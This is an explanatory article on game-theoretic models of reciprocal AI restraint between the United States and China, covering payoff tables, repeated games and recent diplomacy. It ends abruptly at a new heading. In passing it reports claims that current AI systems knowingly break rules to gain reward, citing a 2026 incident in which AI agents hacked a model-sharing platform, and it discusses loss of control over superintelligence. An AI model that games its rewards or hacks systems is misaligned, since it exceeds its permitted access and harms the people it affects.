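# Self-enforcing agreements and reciprocal restraint between the United States and China on AI

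## What a self-enforcing agreement is, and why the United States and China would need one

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it, given how the other party will respond. No court, police force or stronger ally enforces it. Economists developed the idea for dealings between businesses, and between employers and workers, where many promises are too vague for a judge to rule on. Scholars of international relations adopted it because governments have no common authority above them.

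The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a pause agreed between two such powers, starts from an objection that any plan for slowing down has to meet: a government that restrains its own AI industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign programme that carries on. Officials in either country could reasonably raise this objection. One possible answer is reciprocal restraint, in which each state holds back from AI development or use that it could otherwise pursue, on condition that the other does the same. But nobody can force either state to keep such an agreement.

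### Agreements with and without an enforcer

The standard definition comes from the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). Each party decides alone whether to continue the relationship or stop, and it stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. (Present value is what later gains are worth today, which is usually less than the same gains in hand.) Because this test doesn't depend on goodwill, two parties who distrust each other can keep a bargain for decades if both have enough to lose by ending it. But if the gain from stopping grows, or the parties expect the relationship to end sooner, a party that has kept its word for years may have good reason to break it.

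Game theorists describe the same idea as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A strategy can include a reply to the other side, such as "hold back as long as the other side does, and race if it stops". MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who studied unwritten understandings between firms and employees, adopted Robert Aumann's 1974 idea of treating equilibria as self-enforcing agreements. They also required that each side would want to carry out its threatened reply when the time came. This condition is important for two nuclear powers, because a threat can't sustain an agreement once the other side recognizes it as a bluff.

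Three other kinds of agreement can be worded like a self-enforcing one. The first is a contract enforced largely by courts, which can award damages and seize property if, for example, a builder walks off the job. The second is a treaty that depends partly on a third state. Since Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, the United States has given both of them large amounts of aid, and it sends troops to the observer force in Sinai, so each has reasons to comply beyond fear of the other. The third is a pact that only records what both parties would do anyway. If the United States and China promised each other to keep terrorists from stealing their strongest AI models, both would probably comply, but both would have tried to do so without the promise. Such a pact differs from a self-enforcing one in that neither side would behave differently if the other stopped complying.

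An agreement can be designed to be self-enforcing. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for states to join and to comply. Gan lists several agreements among rivals as precedents, including the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country took part in phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals.

No outside party can credibly enforce an agreement against the United States or China. Both have a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council and can veto any resolution against themselves. The United States did so in 1986, after the International Court of Justice ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. China declared a 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea void and carried on as before. Both states have nuclear weapons, which rules out force in all but the most extreme cases. Other countries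 could try economic pressure, but several of those with the most to withhold have sided with the United States. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and six other partners signed a declaration with the United States in mid-November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains. Such a group might put pressure on China, but it is hard to imagine it disciplining the United States.

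A self-enforcing agreement between the two countries would rely on reciprocity, the threat of mutual defection, and reputation. Reciprocity means that each side matches the other's behaviour in kind and roughly in degree. If one delays a large training run, the other does too, and if one resumes, so does the other. Defection means breaking the agreed restraint, openly or in secret, and it puts the whole agreement at risk. A government tempted to defect has to expect that its rival will then race as well, leaving both worse off than before. Reputation matters because a government that breaks one promise will find it harder to persuade its rival and other states to trust the next.

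The trade truce between the two countries already relies on these supports. In late 2025 they struck a one-year deal to roll back some of their trade and technology controls, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, and they have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. No tribunal oversees it, but each side could reimpose the measures it is holding back, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions in kind. So the two governments can make bargains of this type, but it is less clear how far the example applies to AI. A new tariff is public on the day it takes effect and a government can withdraw it within weeks, whereas a secret training run may go undetected and be impossible to reverse.

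### One round of the race

Gan's study supplies a convenient set of numbers for the choice each government faces. In each round a state either holds back or races, without knowing what the other will choose. Four payoffs are possible for it:

- T is what a state gets from racing while the other holds back.
- C is what it gets from mutual restraint.
- R is what it gets when both race.
- S is what it gets from holding back while the other races.

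Many textbooks use the same letters differently, with R for the reward of cooperating and P for the outcome in which nobody does. Gan's players are an unnamed leader and follower. With the two countries in their place, and the American payoff first in each cell, the values are these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | C = 2.5, C = 2.5 | S = 0.6, T = 3.2 |
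| **United States races** | T = 3.2, S = 0.6 | R = 1.0, R = 1.0 |

The payoffs rest on the assumptions that a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that two countries that both race or both hold back split strategic control evenly. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and holding back reduces it by 0.2. The assumed chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all the gains, such as the loss of control over an AI system, is 10 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. If both hold back, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one races, it takes all the strategic control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

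Suppose the two governments play this game once. If China holds back, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. The United States therefore does better to race whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1.0 each, although if both held back, each would get 2.5. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium of the single round, and a game with payoffs in this order (T above C above R above S) is a prisoner's dilemma.

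A promise made beforehand changes none of this, because the payoffs stay the same. An authority that could reliably fine any racing state 1.0 would change it. Holding back would then bring 2.5 against a restrained rival, compared with 2.2 for racing, and 0.6 against a racing rival, compared with nothing for racing. Each state would do better by holding back whatever the other did. No such authority exists for these two states, so the penalty has to come from the rival, which can only impose it later. In Telser's terms, a state in a single round gains 0.7 by stopping the agreement and nothing by continuing it. If the two expect to meet again, a state that takes the extra 0.7 today risks losing the 1.5 by which mutual restraint beats mutual racing in every later round. A betrayed state would want to carry out its threat to race back, because against a racing rival it gets 1.0 by racing and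 only 0.6 by holding back.

Gan presents the decimals as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so they deserve little weight. The single-round result depends only on the assumptions that a state does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint, and that it does better to race if its rival is racing. Either assumption could be false. Giving both countries equal payoffs is also a simplification, because they do not have equal access to chips.

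### What the two could restrain

An agreement could limit the scale of training. Developers train the most capable AI models with large amounts of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A FLOP ceiling would be a fairly clear rule, but both sides could still get more out of each operation through better algorithms.

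A broader agreement would limit the pace of research. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause frontier development in 2035 once systems match the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open. In Gan's own version of a pause, both countries stop research that makes models more capable but continue safety research.

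The two countries could also restrain deployment by agreeing to keep certain systems, or certain uses of them, off the market or out of critical infrastructure. Outsiders can see much of what a company sells but little of what it runs internally. The last option is to restrain military use, where the two leaders have come closest to a common position by saying that humans should stay involved in major military decisions.

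Restraint of any of these kinds can be formal or tacit. Formal restraint is written down, with defined terms and perhaps inspections, and takes time to negotiate. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. In tacit restraint, each side holds back because it sees the other holding back, and since nothing is written, either can deny that there is any arrangement. Tacit restraint can start quickly but is easy to misread, because a delayed training run might be a signal of restraint or just the result of a chip shortage. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, which doesn't require a signed agreement. Signing one makes a breach easier to identify and more embarrassing, but both sides still have to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it.

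### Where the two governments stand

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about incidents. They have not announced any limit on AI development.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (SI), with the next meeting due by November. The two governments also set up a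 channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it was still not operating by mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

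A working channel would be useful, particularly if an accident in one country looked like an attack from the other. But it requires little of either side. Neither gives up any capability by using it, and each would want the warning whatever it thought of the other's intentions, so the channel is close to an agreement to do what both would do anyway. Its success would provide little evidence about whether the two countries could keep a promise that required them to give something up.

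Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times.

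The United States has not softened its position on wider regulation. At the same APEC summit, Trump said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Since 2025, China has instead pushed for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. This disagreement does not rule out a deal between the two countries, but it makes any deal more likely to be bilateral, with no international body to monitor it.

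Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has escalated. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and increases scrutiny of exports of such chips to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The rule cuts Chinese firms off from data centres abroad where they had been renting American computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according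 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The chip rules break no AI agreement, because none exists. They are a way for the United States to slow China without slowing itself, which is close to the opposite of reciprocal restraint. In the table, both states are in the cell where both race, and the United States is trying to widen its lead. The rules might still have some value in a later bargain, because Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits it can check. Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after newer models have overtaken them, perhaps two or three years from now, but he did not make this conditional on any Chinese restraint.

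The next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026. The public exchanges leading up to it have been about trade. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that the United States warned companies about new Chinese regulations, that China's commerce ministry replied sharply, and that the United States complained that Beijing had not eased rare-earth supplies as it promised. The trade truce expires less than four weeks after the summit.

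## Which game the two powers are playing

Both states race in the single round because of the order of the four payoffs, and any other numbers in the same order would give the same result. In a different order the payoffs make a different game, and an agreement has a different job to do. Four orders matter most for restraint:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|
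| Deadlock | T above R above C above S | Race whatever the rival does, and prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T above C above R above S | Race whatever the rival does, although mutual restraint would be better for both |
| Trust dilemma (stag hunt) | C above T above R above S | Hold back if the rival holds back, race if the rival races |
| Harmony | C above T, and S above R | Hold back whatever the rival does |

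In deadlock, the two states have nothing to negotiate, because each prefers both racing to both holding back. In harmony, an agreement would only record what both would do anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, a bargain can benefit both, but each state gains by breaking it, so the bargain can last only if the two expect to deal with each other again. In a trust dilemma, neither state wants to break mutual restraint, even in a single round, and each races only if it expects the other to.

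Lowering one payoff turns the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's numbers into a trust dilemma. Suppose a state racing alone would gain strategic control worth 2.75 instead of the full 4, and the other state would still have none. T, the payoff for racing alone, falls from 3.2 to 0.8 × (1 + 2.75) − 0.8 = 2.2, and the other payoffs stay the same. If China holds back, the United States now gets 2.5 by holding back and 2.2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gives it 1.0, than by holding back, which gives it 0.6. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

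Which of them the two states reach depends on how confident each is about the other. Let p be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Holding back gives the United States an expected payoff of 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p), and racing gives it 2.2p + 1.0(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A US government that thinks China is equally likely to race or hold back will race, although it would much prefer mutual restraint. Each side also has to consider the other's confidence. If Washington is sure that Beijing wants restraint but suspects that Beijing doubts Washington, it should expect Beijing to race out of fear. Inspections could help by raising p, without changing any payoff.

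### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

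If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, two teams both choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their chance of disaster to zero, because winning is no longer worth any extra risk. If the two teams keep an enmity of 1 but can see each other's capability, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

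Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose how carefully to race but give them no option to stop. They also value a disaster at 0, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Both assumptions leave out possible reasons for holding back, which later models include.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the premises used to justify racing are reasons not to race. They accept two premises that they attribute to advocates of an American race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, they argue, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack the data centres before the Americans finish. If the project survives, its developers could lose control of a system that is, by assumption,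 stronger than any army. If they keep control, the few people who command the system could overthrow American democracy.

A state that races alone also faces these dangers, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that T is below C and that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will. They think an agreement could survive with imperfect verification because the gap between T and C is wide.

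The difference between 11 and 57 per cent comes entirely from the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly for the order of their payoffs than for the size of the gaps between them. Even the order depends on a state's estimate of its chances. A government that expected to deter an attack, keep control of its system and preserve its constitution would again put T above C. They also describe a case in which a rational state races despite the danger. If the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that not building it carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it instead, it will build superintelligence if it cares only about its own survival. Its decision depends on its belief about China, as in any trust dilemma.

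Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to work out when each game applies in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. That affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

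In the model, each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe from its own programme, or races, which gives it a speed advantage and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Four variables then determine the payoffs:

- The capability gap is the lead that one state has over the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
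- The cost of lost control measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, in units where a safe victory is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them caused the catastrophe.
- Technological uncertainty covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more of it there is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.

The 15 per cent is a judgement based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. They also cite a large survey in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad, and an older survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent.

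Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with uncertainty set at 0.1, the lower of the two values that Roussel and colleagues plot. Their formulas give these payoffs as the cost of lost control rises:

| Cost of lost control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust dilemma |
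| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues call these regions "worlds". Below a cost of about 1.6, the states are in Preemption, where both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, where both pause if each expects the other to. Above about 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause regardless. Within Trust, the confidence each state needs that the other will pause falls from about 79 per cent at a cost of 2 to about 31 per cent at a cost of 4. The remaining world, Subversion, requires a wide capability gap. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

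Variables other than the harm from lost control can also move a pair of states from one world to another. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals leave Preemption when that harm reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. A capability gap lowers the level of harm at which the leader accepts a mutual pause and raises it for the laggard.

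The results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, equal rivals would stay in Preemption until the cost reached about 2.9. Deadlock can't occur, because Roussel and colleagues assume that racing by both sides adds danger without changing either side's chance of winning, so a mutual pause always beats a mutual race. A government that sees large benefits in reaching superintelligence sooner would reject this assumption. They also assume that the game has a single round, that each state is one rational actor, and that both states know the cost of lost control.

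They concede that decisions depend on perceived costs, and argue that these are rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI poses risks to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up that year. This is good evidence of concern among researchers and the American public, but weaker evidence about the two governments, particularly since the American steps they cite date from the Biden administration.

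### Whether winning brings a decisive lead

A decisive lead is an AI advantage so large that the other side can no longer catch up or punish the leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Katzke and Futerman point out that such dominance requires a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one in time. The superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

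Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it may not dominate one at level 29. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a laggard can train its own systems on the outputs of the leader's. It can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, whose top level means withstanding the best-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3. If theft failed, the laggard could turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

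The main reply is that AI systems could soon improve themselves so quickly that a lead of months becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the faster the systems improve, the less likely the leading state is to keep control of them. That is a fair point about the value of winning, but it doesn't help the state that finishes second.

They express their doubts in a set of payoffs that start as a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a race reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and the difficulty of gaining a decisive lead reduces the payoff for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the smallest doubt about the rival's restraint still makes racing better. A state gains nothing by holding back against a restrained rival and loses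 1 by holding back against a racing one. The case for restraint therefore rests on deterrence and cooperation, which they propose as ways to make a rival less likely to race.

In Gan's payoffs, the loser's outcome matters as much as the winner's. The example in which T fell to 2.2 left the restrained state with no strategic control. If that state instead kept the remaining 1.25, because its nuclear weapons still worked and its own AI was not far behind, S would rise to 0.8 × (1 + 1.25) − 0.2 = 1.6. Holding back would then be better whatever the other side did, and the game would be harmony. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the loser ends up with nothing.

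Specialists disagree about whether nuclear weapons would still deter a state that had superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that superintelligence could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the outcome is very hard to predict, and that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement, and a cautious defence ministry is likely to plan for the worse case.

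### Whether losing control is a shared cost

An AI system that escaped human control would threaten rival states as well as the one that built it. Rendall and colleagues infer that no state wants its rivals to lose control, and compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also argue that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident makes the danger easier for governments to imagine, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe would be with far more capable systems.

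The risk of a shared catastrophe gives a state a reason to hold back only to the extent that its restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. In Gan's payoffs, a state that holds back while its rival races cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 20 per cent. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals and low uncertainty, it cuts the chance only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the racing rival usually wins. One state's restraint achieves little if the danger comes mainly from whoever wins the race, but dropping out could make the other side more careful if the danger comes mainly from the pressure of a close race.

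Which game the states are in depends on how much they value survival and how likely a lone racer is to cause catastrophe. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of full control at 4. If survival is worth more than 3, a state would rather hold back alone than join a race, although racing alone would still be its first choice. Game theorists call this order of preferences chicken, and in it each state tries to make the other give way. If survival is worth more than 8, the game becomes harmony. If survival stays at 1 but the risk from a lone racer rises above 34 per cent, the game becomes a trust dilemma. So fear of catastrophe generally favours restraint, but it makes an agreement self-enforcing in a single round only in some of these cases.

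Some officials might accept the danger anyway. In a 2025 strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Others might think their own country would be more careful than its rival. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. A government that believed this would see racing as a way to reduce the shared risk. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

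### What the two governments seem to believe

Trump has repeatedly stressed the value of winning. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", but denied playing down the risks. At the United Nations on 22 September he repeated his line about winning, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI", and said the United States led China "by a lot", as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). In early November he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), though he was urging American states to welcome the industry at the time.

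Taken literally, the September remarks describe deadlock, at least for the United States. If we assume in Gan's model that there is no risk of catastrophe and that the United States wins any race, its payoff from racing is 1 + 4 − 0.8 = 4.2 whatever China does, compared with 1 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.8 from mutual restraint. A president who believed this would have no reason to limit development.

However, public remarks are weak evidence of payoffs, especially when the speaker is also trying to reassure investors and voters. Trump's conduct is mixed. He has agreed to a dialogue and claimed agreement on "joint guardrails". Rendall and colleagues, writing before the chip rule of November, took his repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that Washington had not consistently been racing. His remarks are stronger evidence that he puts T high and S low than that he has weighed C.

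Evidence about China is thinner, and most of it comes from Western scholars. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously trying to win such a race, "at any rate in public", and note that much of the lobbying behind the story comes from American technology companies. Dung wrote or co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, including the one by Rendall and colleagues, so those three are not independent of one another.

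There is some evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to a commentary that Roussel and colleagues cite, though this is a company's plan and not government policy. Chinese strategists also attach great importance to what they call asymmetric strategic stability, which Katzke and Futerman say relies on mutual vulnerability between powers. If Chinese officials came to think that an American AI system could end that vulnerability, they would put a very low value on holding back alone. Xi's calls for cooperation on AI safety suggest that he sees some shared danger, but they also suit a country that is behind. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site Townhall, reports that in August 2026 China joined the other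 G20 members in non-binding principles that reserve new AI rules for demonstrated harms, which do not yet include catastrophic loss of control.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States and China may not both be racing in the strict sense that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, in which the wish to reach AGI first drives a state's AI policy. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between the two countries. Whether both are racing would matter little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better to race whatever it believes about the other, but it could decide the outcome in a trust dilemma. There, an American government that wrongly believed China was racing would race in response, and China would then have good reason to race too.

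The two governments may also be playing different games. Suppose China is in a trust dilemma, but the United States expects to win and so ranks its payoffs as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, the United States races, and China expects this and races too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

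## How the future keeps rivals to a bargain, and what a decisive lead does to it

Racing is the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be if the two states expect to face the same choice every year. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and the influence of later rounds the shadow of the future.

### The threat to race for ever

Under the simplest agreement of this kind, both sides hold back until either one races, and then both race forever. Rasmusen (2005) calls this the grim strategy in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. Whether it deters a breach depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state puts on the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 the year after is worth 0.81. A low δ can reflect impatience or a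 belief that the relationship won't last until the next round.

Take the payoffs from Gan's study again (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) and suppose that both governments follow the grim strategy. A government that keeps the agreement gets C in every round, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A government that breaks it gets T once and R in every later round, which is worth

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

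Keeping the agreement is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or 0.318. The numerator is what a state gains by racing for one round, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other side races too. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 25, compared with 12.2 for breaking it. Even a government that valued next year's payoff at only a third of this year's would keep the agreement.

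A "round" here is the time the other side takes to respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models a breach that goes unanswered for a fixed period and reaches the same condition, with the discount factor over that period in place of δ. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year, a breach would have to go unanswered for about eleven years before it left the government better off than complying. On these payoffs, slow detection would hardly matter. This assumes that the victim can still punish the breach when it finds out.

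The best-known work on the subject is by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod showed that nobody can profit by exploiting tit for tat if δ is high enough. With Gan's numbers, δ must be at least 0.368, slightly above the 0.318 that the grim strategy needs, because tit for tat punishes more mildly. The payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments stayed the same from move to move, and no player could gain enough in one move to make the other's reply irrelevant.

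### Many possible bargains, including none

Mutual restraint is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can use the threat of a permanent return to the single-round equilibrium to sustain any outcome that both prefer to it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved more generally that in any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each more than the worst the other could force on it. Economists call such results folk theorems because nobody is sure who first had the idea.

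In Gan's game, the lowest payoff one state can force on the other is 1.0, because the other can always race too. The theorem therefore covers every arrangement that gives both states more than 1.0 on average. Suppose an agreement let the United States race in one round out of four while China held back throughout. The United States would average about 2.68 a round and China about 2.03, which is still far better for China than a race. The same agreement with the roles reversed would be just as sustainable.

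A long future makes restraint possible, but the two states still have to settle on it, because mutual racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. If each expects the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by holding back alone. Gan finds the same in a more detailed game of an AI pause. Rasmusen concludes that, in an infinitely repeated game, it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour will arise just because it is an equilibrium.

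At δ = 0.9, the two sides need little trust to start. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing will either follow the grim strategy or race in every round. If Beijing follows the grim strategy, Washington gains 12.8 (25 minus 12.2) by holding back. If Beijing always races, Washington loses 0.4 by holding back for one round before it finds out. Washington therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is even a 3 per cent chance that Beijing will reciprocate. In the single-round trust dilemma with a lower T, the equivalent figure was 57 per cent.

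A weakness in this reasoning is that after a breach both sides would want to abandon the threat, since each would get 1.0 a round by racing and could get 2.5 by going back to restraint. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats are implausible when punishing one player also hurts the other, because the players can renegotiate instead of carrying them out. They show that in many games this limits the cooperation players can sustain. Restraint may still be sustainable here, because the punishment needn't last for ever. If one round of mutual racing is followed by a return to restraint, the offender loses 1.5δ, which exceeds its gain of 0.7 whenever δ is above about 0.47. The two governments would still have to resist the temptation to skip that round.

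### A breakout that ends the game

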